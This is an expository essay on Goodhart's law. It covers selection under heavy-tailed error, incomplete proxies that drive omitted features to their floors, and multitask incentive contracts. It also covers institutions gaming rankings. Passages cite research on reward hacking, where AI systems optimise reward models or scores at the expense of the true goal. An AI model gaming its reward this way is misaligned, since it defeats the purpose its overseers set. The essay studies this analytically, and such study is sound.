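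El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this by keeping only the options above a cut-off score and then raising the cut-off. In two of their cases, the good is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of it with a standard deviation of about 0.0135. The score seems superb, with a correlation of 0.999 between score and good. The cases differ only in the shape of the error. An exponential error becomes 2.7 times rarer with each additional 0.0135. A power-law error becomes about six times rarer each time its size doubles, which is a much slower decline once errors are large. Their settings give these averages:

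| Options kept | Average good, exponential error | Average good, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10 percent | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

As selection continues, the power-law average falls all the way back to 0.50, what the chooser would get by picking at random.

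A comparison between a perfect option, whose good is 1, and a worthless one, whose good is 0, shows why. To score 1.1, the perfect option needs an error of 0.1 and the worthless one needs 1.1. Under the power law, the perfect option is about 400 times as likely to reach that score. To score 5, they need errors of 4 and 5, and the perfect option is only 1.7 times as likely to reach it. At a score of 101, it is only about 3 percent more likely, so the difference in quality hardly affects which option passes. Under the exponential error, one extra unit of good multiplies an option's chance of passing by the same large factor at every cut-off above 1, so the average good of the options that pass stays the same as the cut-off rises.

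El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call a case weak when further selection becomes useless, and strong when it becomes harmful and score and good are negatively correlated among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which that correlation shrinks towards zero but the good keeps rising towards its maximum. They also call a case strong only if the good falls to its minimum. The power-law column is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one, because its average stops falling at 0.50, above the minimum.

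The main results that assume independence are these.

| Good | Error | Average good as the cut-off rises | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Rises without limit | Benign |
| Evenly spread, 0 to 1 | Exponential | Levels off just below the maximum | Weak |
| Evenly spread, 0 to 1 | Power law | Peaks, then returns to the overall average | Strong (2024 sense) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Rises without limit | No failure |

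The last row matters because some goods have heavy tails themselves. If a few research projects are worth thousands of times more than the rest, an extreme score may well indicate one of those few.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, covers broader families of distributions. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the good's, the expected good returns to its overall average. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the good has no upper limit, the expected good rises without limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extended this work to the reward models that score AI systems.

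The sequel also proves that if the error is independent of the good, selection can never do worse on average than a random choice. For any fixed error, requiring the total to exceed the cut-off means requiring the good to exceed some level, and removing the options below that level cannot lower the average. A commenter on the original post therefore objected to the word "catastrophic", since the worst outcome is to end up where one started. The authors replied that they were referring to "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for losing a skill completely, and that a random outcome could itself be very bad.

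El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective to be when the error may have a thick tail. If the correlation between score and good is 0.9, one should keep at least the top 49 percent of options, and if it is 0.99, at least the top 14 percent. This is too strict as a general rule, because it would allow no selection among the 1,000 exercise programmes, where the correlation is 0.71, even though picking the top scorer raises the expected good from 0 to 2.3.

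### Errors that depend on the good

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in these theorems. The step counter on the dog has a large discrepancy and does its owner no good, and shortcuts often have this combination. Another commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* similarly objected that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions, which independent noise models poorly. The authors agreed that the extremal mechanism is probably more important overall, but said they had meant to model the regressional one.

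Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that good and error are independent in two settings. In one, the two are jointly normal, with any correlation between them, and the error varies less than the good. This case stays benign. Suppose the good has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25. If they are independent, the expected good at a high score is 80 percent of the score. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 71 percent, and with a correlation of −0.5, the expected good equals the score. The condition on the variances is necessary because, if the error varied more than the good and had a strong negative correlation with it, high scores would indicate bad options from the start.

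In their other setting, the good averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, the error has a power-law tail, and worse options tend to have larger errors. Selecting for higher scores then pushes the average good toward 0. In one version, options scoring above 10 have an average good of about 0.14, and those scoring above 20 have an average of about 0.0025. Surprisingly, the good falls faster when the error has a somewhat lighter tail, because an extreme error is then even stronger evidence of a bad option.

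El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which the good falls without limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of good, so a routine check for bias would find nothing wrong. The error differs only in its tail, which is thicker for worse options.

A light tail also doesn't guarantee safety when the error depends on the good. An example in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* starts with a normal good of variance 1 and a normal error of variance 4. If they are independent, an option that scores 10 has an expected good of 2. If the measure then becomes perfectly accurate for every option whose good is above 1 or below −1, and the error stays the same for those in between, the expected good at that score falls to at most about 1. Almost all the options that score 10 are now mediocre ones with large errors, because errors no longer raise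 the scores of excellent options.

### Estimating the tail

Applying any of these theorems requires knowing how the largest errors behave, and ordinary checks reveal little about them. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, an error more than ten times the standard deviation occurs in about one in 860 options under the power law and one in 22,000 under the exponential. Even under the power law, an auditor who found the true value of 1,000 randomly chosen options would have about a 30 percent chance of seeing no such error. The auditor is also least likely to have sampled the options at the very top, where the two cases diverge.

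Health data are also sparse at the extremes. *Association of daily step counts and step intensity with mortality* reports that, among adults with a common form of liver disease, mortality was 65 percent lower for those taking 8,000 to 11,999 steps a day than for those taking fewer than 4,000 (95 percent confidence interval, 39 to 79 percent). For those taking 12,000 or more, it was 55 percent lower than in the same comparison group, but the interval was wider, from 7 to 78 percent. These figures don't show whether mortality keeps falling, levels off or rises again at high step counts, which anyone choosing a very high target would need to know.

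Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that when nobody can write down the good exactly, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy or locate the breaking point in advance. They treat the strong case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a system can go wrong in many ways that its training objective does not constrain. They are right about this ignorance, and it is a reason for caution. But the unknown tail may be light, and even a heavy one does little damage under mild selection. In the example above, the two errors give the same results as long as selection is no stricter than the top 1 percent.

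The theorems also describe what happens as the cut-off rises without limit, but many real scores have a ceiling. On an exam marked out of 100, no error can exceed 100 marks, so the errors cannot follow a true power law. The outcome at the highest cut-off depends on which candidates get full marks, and this cannot be worked out from a theorem about infinite tails.

Studies of success and merit give different answers. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) built a simple model in which the average skill of those who survive selection first rises and then falls, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking. The editorial *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* summarises work by Liu and Tsay, who compared academic papers' citations with academics' judgements of the papers' impact. The two diverged most among moderately successful papers. Early attention could bring a weaker paper many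 citations, but the most cited papers needed both early attention and high quality.

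## What happens to the features a measure leaves out?

A measure can record the features it covers perfectly and still do harm through those it omits. Suppose an academic department counts its publications accurately and tries to publish as many as possible. Its members have limited time, so the hours for extra papers must eventually come from something the count leaves out, such as making each paper original. Unlike the disappointment in the exercise trials, this loss does not come from luck or error in the scores.

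Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled this kind of loss in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They had in mind a designer who gives a machine an incomplete objective. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Sven Neth points out that the model is general enough to apply equally to a school that pursues test scores.

### A model with a budget

The model describes the state of the world by n numbers, one for each feature that matters. It has four other parts:

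- True utility depends on all n features, and rises when any of them rises and the rest stay the same.
- The proxy depends on only k of the features, where k is less than n, and rises with each of those.
- A cost function also rises with every feature. A state is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed budget.
- Each feature has a floor, a lowest possible value.

All three functions are continuous, so a small enough change in the features makes only a small change in utility, proxy or cost.

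Neth's example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and both floors are 0. A state is feasible if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

so each extra unit of a feature doubles what that feature costs. The best feasible state divides the budget equally, with happiness and beauty both at about 3.32 and true utility at 6.64. The proxy is highest when beauty is 0 and happiness is about 4.25, where true utility is also 4.25.

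Starting from 3 units of each, someone who maximises happiness and gives up beauty only when necessary would pass through these states:

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, happiness can rise while beauty stays the same because some of the budget is unspent. After that, each additional unit of happiness requires a larger loss of beauty than the one before. In the last step, beauty falls by one unit and happiness rises by 0.08 of a unit.

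### Why unmentioned features fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens to every unmentioned feature in the model. If the optimisation settles on a state where the proxy is as high as it can be, all the unmentioned features are at their floors. The proof supposes the opposite, that the proxy has reached its maximum while beauty is still above its floor, and derives a contradiction:

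1. Lower beauty by a small amount, keeping it above the floor. The proxy does not change, because beauty does not enter it.
2. Cost rises with every feature, so lowering beauty has reduced the cost and left some of the budget unspent.
3. Cost is continuous, so some small increase in happiness will fit within the unspent budget.
4. The proxy rises with happiness, so the new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than the supposed maximum.

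The proof does not establish whether the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that it "may not even be suboptimal". In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Although x adds to true utility, moving a unit from x to y always gains more than it loses, so a proxy that ignores x leads to the best feasible state.

### When the loss has no limit

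To find out when such trades must eventually turn bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Ignoring the floors, the states that are within budget and reach at least a given level of utility form a set. Compactness requires this set to be closed and bounded for every level, so moving far enough in any direction either breaks the budget or drops utility below that level.

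The happiness and beauty example satisfies the condition. Neither feature can exceed 4.32, because 2 to that power is 20. If the total must be at least 6, neither can fall below 1.68. The example with x + y ≤ 5 violates the condition, because x can fall to −1,000 while y rises to 1,005, and utility keeps growing.

They proved that compactness holds exactly when, for any incomplete proxy, any feature it omits and any level of utility, the feature's floor can be set low enough that maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility to that level or below. Lowering the floor on beauty from 0 to −10, for example, would raise the highest possible proxy value only from 4.25 to 4.32, but true utility at that maximum would fall from 4.25 to −5.68.

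They also give a sufficient condition for Compactness, mainly that returns diminish. As a feature increases, the utility gained per unit of extra cost must never rise and must shrink towards zero. Utility and cost must also each be a sum of separate contributions from the features, and the cost per extra unit of any feature must stay above some positive minimum.

Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain proxy failure. It is too weak because the theorem only shows that a proxy would fail if the minimum value of an omitted feature were low enough. Suppose the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, for a true utility of 4. Compactness holds, but maximising happiness raises true utility to 4.25 because beauty cannot fall below 0. Lowering that minimum to −0.3 would turn the gain into a loss.

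Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration has a similar limit. They imagine a content recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. True utility is the sum of the features, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. In the simulation, true utility ended below its starting level whichever two features the proxy included. The best state has 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. Maximising the sum of any two gives about 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. The omitted features fall no further than zero because a negative value uses as much of the limit of 100 as a positive value of the same size. Maximising the proxy would therefore lower true utility in a system that began with 4 of each feature, a total of 16, but raise it in one that began with 3 of each, a total of 12.

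Neth argues that Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never fall below some number, every state within budget reaches at least that number, and the set of all such states extends downwards without limit. But proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales x + y to between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve that keeps all the states in the same order. The best state and the proxy's maximum don't change, but Compactness no longer holds.

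This second objection shows that something other than Compactness makes the proxy fail in the example. It does not count against the theorem, which is about unlimited loss, because a utility with a lowest value cannot fall without limit.

### Neth's balance conditions

Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its floor. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their floors, so it cannot lead to a best state if this condition holds.

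Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned feature is above its floor at the start, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. When both conditions hold, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than doing nothing. In the example, the highest total possible without beauty is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for any start that has some beauty and a total above 4.25. Starting with 3 units of each feature meets this condition, but starting with 2 units of each does not.

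To support Minimal Balance, Neth imagines the features as parties bargaining over a fixed budget. A good settlement would probably give something to at least one of the parties that the proxy leaves out. For Actual Balance, Neth suggests that the present state is at least somewhat well-rounded, and that there may be reasons for it that nobody has measured.

These conditions also assume less about utility. Minimal Balance needs only a fact about which states are best, and Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The proof shows that beauty will fall to its minimum, and if any state without beauty is worse than the present one, the conclusion follows almost immediately. A critic of school exam targets would have to show, without help from the model, that losing all citizenship teaching, for example, would make a school worse than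 it is now, however much its results improved.

Neth also defines two measures of the true utility lost by maximizing a proxy, which do need a common scale. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum, the same quantity as regret in the previous section. Actual proxy loss is the true utility at the start minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum.

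| Start | True utility at start | True utility at proxy's maximum | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| 2 of each | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

Ideal proxy loss, here 2.40, is the most utility worth giving up to find and maximise true utility instead of maximising the proxy. If doing so used up 1 unit, then by Neth's rule it would be better than maximising the proxy, because 1 is less than 2.40. But it would leave a utility of 5.64, and someone who already has 3 units of each feature has a utility of 6 and would do better to change nothing. The decision therefore depends on both losses.

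### Mentioning every feature

Adding the missing features to the proxy does not guarantee a good result, since the proxy can still weigh them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that rise with every feature that matters but trade the features off at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant manager cares about both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. A proxy that rises with both can still be highest when satisfaction has been sacrificed completely.

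They proved that when the feasible states are bounded, such a proxy can lead to any state on the frontier, where no feature can increase without another decreasing. Its worst possible result is therefore the worst state on the frontier. Neth's example shows how wrong the weights have to be:

| Proxy | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4x + y | 4 | 2 | 6 |
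| 9x + y | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 19x + y | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| x | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

In this case, even a rough weight for beauty is much better than none. Giving it a quarter of its proper weight loses only 0.64, though giving it a nineteenth is as bad as leaving it out. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist, not how likely anyone is to end up with one.

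### Can a proxy be safe to pursue?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies on which a higher score never means a worse result on the true goal. They compared policies, which are rules for choosing actions and may leave some choices to chance. Two rewards are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and "unhackable" if they never do. Even when two rewards are unhackable, one may treat as equal two policies that the other distinguishes.

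Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. If it also rewards the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the kitchen, the only room it leaves out, is worth no more than either of the others.

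The proxy is safe when the robot can make only definite choices, but it becomes hackable if the robot can toss a coin to decide. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic half the time scores 0.5 on average. Their true values are 1 and 1.5, so the policy with the higher proxy score is the worse one.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version for settings with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that the set of available policies contains an open set, which means roughly that the probabilities in at least one policy can all shift slightly in any direction and the result will still be an available policy. Two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or if one of them gives all the policies the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action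 in each state. If the weights in two such sums differ by more than scale, some small change in policy will raise one sum and lower the other. For example, the robot could clean the attic slightly more often and reduce how often it cleans the kitchen by twice that amount, which raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The result still holds when we consider only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, because that set also contains an open set. It does not hold for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list with some variety, and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward and does not give every policy the same score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by requiring that the policies' frequencies of states and actions do not all lie on a single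 line. Even then, the proxy somebody has chosen may be hackable, as the reward for cleaning only the attic shows.

A hackable proxy may be harmless in practice, because the definition counts every reversal, including one that nobody would ever come across. Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is arguably too strict. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes would get a low score for solving climate change, which would do enormous good, but it is very unlikely to discover how. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), also call the definition too restrictive. It is still useful for showing that, where policies can vary continuously, almost no simplification guarantees that improving the score won't make things worse.

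### Before the maximum, and without real trade-offs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem describes the proxy's maximum, which most people never reach. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a related model of an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort and is only partly guided by the score. Wang and Huang wrote it for AI agents, but the mathematics applies to any worker.

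Suppose a worker has 40 hours to divide between two equally important tasks, only one of which counts towards the score. Each task's value is the square root of the hours spent on it. The worker puts some weight on the score and the rest on the real goal.

| Weight on the score | Hours on scored task | Hours on unscored task | Value lost, compared with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
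| 0.5 | 32 | 8 | 5 percent |
| 0.9 | 39.6 | 0.4 | 23 percent |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 29 percent |

Wang and Huang proved that in their model, a worker who puts any weight on the score gives unscored tasks at most their ideal share of effort, and usually less. In this example, the worker still spends some time on the unscored task until they care only about the score, because the first few minutes of work on it are very productive. If early work were less productive, the worker might abandon the task sooner. The losses are modest while the worker still cares about the goal, so omitting a feature can distort effort without ruining the result.

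The model also predicts little about what happens first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that true utility rises at first if the proxy contains the features that currently add the most utility per unit of budget, and if the optimiser wastes nothing. With 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty, for instance, the budget is fully used, but gaining a little more happiness means giving up only a quarter as much beauty. Pursuing happiness raises true utility until the two are equal. Without the assumption about waste, true utility could fall immediately, because an optimiser might destroy a lot of beauty for a trivial gain in happiness. Neither theorem gives a timescale for these changes.

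*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Under its assumptions, optimizing a proxy as far as possible leads to catastrophe unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the true goal. But some proxies that carry very little information can still improve on the starting point if they are optimized only to a limited extent. The result does not establish how far to optimize a particular proxy.

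The assumption that every feature uses up budget matters at least as much as the distance from the maximum. It fails when an omitted feature supports a recorded one, as the old forest soil supported German spruce on Scott's account. Depleting the soil does not allow more timber in the long run, so a forester who maximised timber over several generations would look after the soil. The model fits the peasants' losses better, because grazing and medicinal plants competed with timber for the same land.

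Pursuing a measure can also improve the features it leaves out. Someone who walks more to raise a step count may see more of the neighbours, which the counter does not record. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion, but argue that some of it remains wherever the links are imperfect.

### A dilemma for maximisers

Neth points out that decision theory advises people to maximise utility but does not supply the utility function. Nobody can write down a broad function that might capture everything that matters. People can write down a narrow one, such as income, but maximising it will eventually do harm if unmentioned features matter in the way that Actual Balance describes. Neth concludes more broadly that consequentialist decision procedures, which tell people to choose whatever has the best outcome, are often self-defeating in the long run. Neth's examples are cost-benefit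 analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

A defender of decision theory could reply that nobody needs to write the utility function down, because anyone whose preferences satisfy the theory's axioms already acts as if maximising one, like the person choosing between three flats. Neth answers that satisfying the axioms guarantees only consistency, and an agent can consistently pursue something terrible. But Neth thinks people can sometimes avoid the harm by changing the proxy or stopping when things get worse, provided they notice in time.

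The dilemma is serious for an organisation that tries to maximise a single function in everything it does, but less so for a ministry that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose between three routes for a road. The proof that omitted features fall to their minimum levels assumes that there is always another feasible state with slightly less of what the proxy omits and slightly more of what it counts. A list of three routes may contain no such state, and the route with the best score might also be the most beautiful. If engineers keep redesigning the road to improve its score, each redesign adds an option, and the ministry's position becomes more like the one in the model.

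## How do people change their behaviour when they are measured?

Engineers who redesign a road to improve its score create options that were not on the ministry's first list. People whose pay or reputation depends on a score can likewise find new ways of working that raise it. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists for each key they struck. John and colleagues recount that some typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key over and over.

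### Three kinds of action

When typists are paid per keystroke, every minute they spend checking a letter for errors costs them money, because checking is useful but adds few keystrokes. They therefore tend to check less and to put some of their effort into tapping one key over and over instead of real typing, since this also raises the count.

John and colleagues give two conditions for this pressure: feedback is based on the proxy, and there are ways to score highly without serving the goal. The typist example meets both. A typist on a fixed wage would have no reason to tap a key repeatedly, and one whose counter ignored repeated letters would need another trick. The pressure also grows with the stakes. Even when both conditions hold, other forces can limit the damage. For example, a firm that pays for useless keystrokes loses money, so its managers have a motive to change the scheme.

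The typists knew what they were doing, but a measure can also be gamed without intent. John and colleagues give the example of marsupials, some of which bear more young than they have teats. In 1920 a researcher described 18 newborn opossums that reached the pouch and competed for 13 teats. The race seems to screen the young for quality, with speed as the proxy, and marsupials are born with exceptionally strong forearms. A weak infant that has put its growth into its forearms can, without planning it, beat a healthier one that has grown evenly. Intention still makes gaming faster, because a person can read the rules of a scheme and find the shortcut before anyone has tried it.

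A proxy can also fail when nobody is looking for shortcuts, through Manheim and Garrabrant's causal mechanism. Suppose good management gives hospitals both short waits and low death rates. A hospital that shortens its waits by hiring a scheduling clerk may leave its death rate unchanged. In the adversarial mechanism, a manager alters the waiting list to keep their job. Preventing causal failures requires knowing what causes what, while preventing adversarial ones also requires knowing what the manager wants and can get away with.

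### Objections to the general account

Commentaries published with the article question its vocabulary. If the phenomenon is as primitive as John and colleagues believe, "goal", "agent" and "failure" are misleading words for it, and somebody has to decide whose goal counts. Drug addiction looks like a failure when judged by a person's long-term plans. But the brain's dopamine system is responding to the drug as it normally responds to rewards, and a willing addict might not see a failure.

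John and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say any claim of proxy failure depends on the goal of a particular regulator. In their example, a company wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by the number of calls they make. Someone who cuts calls short to fit in more of them does well by the call count but badly by the department's goal. The objection doesn't refute the causal claim, since effort shifts towards short calls however the result is described. But it does mean that the theory cannot settle which goal ought to count.

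Other commentators think the picture of one regulator and its agents is too simple for universities. They argue that people there who are judged by different proxies make one another's proxies less reliable, and that outsiders take advantage of this. For example, a researcher who needs publications and a journal that needs submissions can raise each other's numbers without improving any science, and a publisher can charge them for it.

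The second condition, that people can get a high score without achieving the goal, largely restates what it means for a proxy to diverge from its goal. The two conditions therefore explain why a proxy can fail but don't predict how badly it will. Economists have gone further by including how burdensome the effort is and how large the reward is.

### When a fixed wage is best

Earlier theory predicted that employers would often pay for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began by asking why many jobs instead pay a fixed wage, even where good measures of output exist.

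One of their examples is a builder hired to remodel a house. The homeowner wants the work done carefully and on time, but only the completion date can go into a contract, and the job is worthless if the builder takes no care. Suppose the builder likes the work well enough to do 40 hours a week for a fixed wage. An hour of care is exactly as tiring as an hour of hurrying, so the builder is willing to divide the 40 hours however the homeowner prefers.

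Now the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time. Even if the bonus is tiny, an hour of hurrying pays the builder more than an hour of care and takes no more effort, so the builder spends every hour hurrying and the job ends up worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract of this type is a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

The result is so stark because only pay gives the builder a reason to prefer one task over the other. A builder with some pride in the work would still take some care. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, in which the best bonus depends on how the tasks interact. They apply it to teachers who teach both basic skills and higher-order thinking, when exams measure only the basic skills.

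Let t₁ be the amount of basic skills taught and t₂ the amount of higher-order thinking, with each unit worth 1. Suppose the teacher's personal cost is

½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂.

The last two terms mean that the teacher enjoys some teaching of both kinds and will do it without a bonus. If k is positive, more work on one task makes the other more tiring, and if k is negative, it makes the other easier. If we ignore risk, the best bonus under this formula is 1 − k per unit of basic skills.

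| Interaction | Best bonus | Basic skills, without and with bonus | Higher-order thinking, without and with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete (k = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.67, 1.33 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| No interaction (k = 0) | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Tasks help each other (k = −0.5) | 1.5 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |

In the model, when teaching basic skills, which is measured, competes with teaching higher-order thinking, which is not, even the best bonus halves the teaching of higher-order thinking, though the gain in basic skills outweighs the loss. When the two tasks help each other, rewarding the measured one also improves the unmeasured one. Opponents of test-based pay in effect assume that the tasks compete, and some supporters assume that they help each other. The model does not show which assumption is true of a real classroom.

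In the early 1990s, the business school at the University of Rochester changed its evaluation and rewards to improve teaching. Teaching ratings rose but research output fell, according to work summarised in Thiele's *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (2007). By contrast, when a firm that installed car windscreens moved from salaries to payment per windscreen, output increased, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted faster workers. Gibbons, who cites this case in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001), regards it as an exception because few jobs are so narrow and so easy to check.

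### Distortion as an angle

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, risk and distortion. Risk is how much luck affects the measure. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises value, which Baker expressed as an angle. Gibbons presents the idea without risk, which makes it easiest to follow.

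A worker chooses amounts of two actions, a₁ and a₂, at a personal cost of ½a₁² + ½a₂². Their value to the employer is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the value weights. Measured performance is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the measure weights. The worker receives a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of measured performance.

1. The worker does more of each action until its extra cost equals its extra pay, which gives a₁ = b·g₁ and a₂ = b·g₂. The measure weights therefore fix the mix of actions, and the bonus changes only the amount.
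2. The surplus is value minus the cost of effort, or b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²).
3. The surplus is highest when b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) ÷ (g₁² + g₂²).
4. At that bonus, the surplus is ½(f₁² + f₂²) × cos²θ, where θ is the angle between an arrow drawn to the point (f₁, f₂) and one drawn to (g₁, g₂).

If the employer could pay for value directly, the surplus would be ½(f₁² + f₂²). The best contract therefore yields cos²θ of that surplus.

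If the value weights are (1, 1) and the measure weights are (1, 0), both actions matter equally but the measure records only the first. The arrows are 45 degrees apart. The best bonus is 1, and the worker responds with one unit of the first action and none of the second. This produces a value of 1 at a cost of ½, so the surplus is ½. Ideally, the worker would do one unit of each action, for a value of 2, a cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. The contract therefore achieves half the ideal surplus, which is the squared cosine of 45 degrees.

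Keeping the value weights at (1, 1), other measures give these results:

| Measure weights | Angle | Best bonus | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0° | 1 | 100 percent |
| (2, 1) | 18° | 0.6 | 90 percent |
| (1, 0) | 45° | 1 | 50 percent |
| (3, −1) | 63° | 0.2 | 20 percent |
| (1, −1) | 90° | 0 | 0 |

A negative weight means that neglecting or damaging the second task raises the score. In the last row, the measure rewards harm exactly as much as help, so the employer does best to ignore the measure.

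Measuring something useless can do as much harm as omitting something useful. If only the first action has value but the measure counts both equally, the angle is again 45 degrees and the contract reaches half the ideal. The worker now wastes effort on the second action, as the typists did at lunch.

The size of the bonus also matters. With measure weights of (1, 0), a bonus of 2 makes the worker do two units of the first action, which have a value of 2 and a cost of 2. This leaves no surplus, though the measure is no worse than it was at a bonus of 1.

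Gibbons uses the model to separate alignment from correlation. A division's earnings and its company's share price may correlate closely because booms and recessions move both. Earnings can still be a poor basis for pay, since a manager can raise them this year by neglecting the long term. A measure's usefulness for setting pay depends on alignment, meaning whether the actions that raise it also raise value. Past data may show little about alignment if outside events caused most of the movement.

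Other assumptions change how much the employer gets. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) extends the squared cosine to contracts with several measures. These contracts can achieve the full ideal surplus if the measures together reflect everything of value. Thiele considers workers who cannot be made to pay anything back to the employer. The employer then sets half the usual bonus and keeps a profit of half of cos²θ as a share of the ideal surplus, or a quarter when θ is 45 degrees.

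The bonus in the worked case is also less harmful in one respect than the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's. Effort on the first action doesn't make the second harder, so paying for the first doesn't take effort from the second. The bonus merely fails to produce the missing half of the surplus, whereas the builder's bonus destroyed care that the homeowner had been getting for free.

A bonus on the measured task can work well when workers also care about the unmeasured one. If a worker values the unmeasured task at 1 per unit for its own sake, a bonus of 1 on the measured task produces the ideal result. Chaigneau (2026) similarly argues in *Misaligned Agents* that firms do best to hire managers biased towards the poorly measured part of the job and then pay them strongly for the rest. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) finds the same for firms that pursue both profit and social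 impact. On this view, a large profit bonus at a charitable firm may be meant to balance a manager's devotion to the mission.

Firms seem to take distortion into account. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined car dealership managers' contracts, using data on each measure's risk, distortion and potential for manipulation. Firms appeared to base the main bonus on the best measure available and to use others to balance it. An employer can redesign a contract that works badly, but people who face a public ranking or a government target often have no employer they can ask to change it.

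### Law school rankings

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. In the period that the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied, reputation surveys made up 40 percent of a school's score. Most of the rest came from its entering students' test scores and grades, its graduates' employment, and its spending.

Espeland and Sauder (2007), in *Rankings and Reactivity*, used interviews with people in law schools to trace how law school rankings changed what the schools did. Reactivity is their term for changes people make because someone is measuring them. Schools looked for the components of the ranking formula they could most easily control. Many set targets for test scores and grades. Some moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, which the formula did not count, and some gave their own graduates temporary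 jobs that raised the employment rate. Schools also put money into scholarships for applicants with high scores, which left less for applicants in financial need.

A follow-up study by the same researchers, based on interviews with 137 administrators and faculty members, found that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank and that many were spending heavily in a kind of arms race, the ABA Journal reported in 2009. Some students came to adopt the rankings as their own goal, which is a different process from a school trying to improve its rank.

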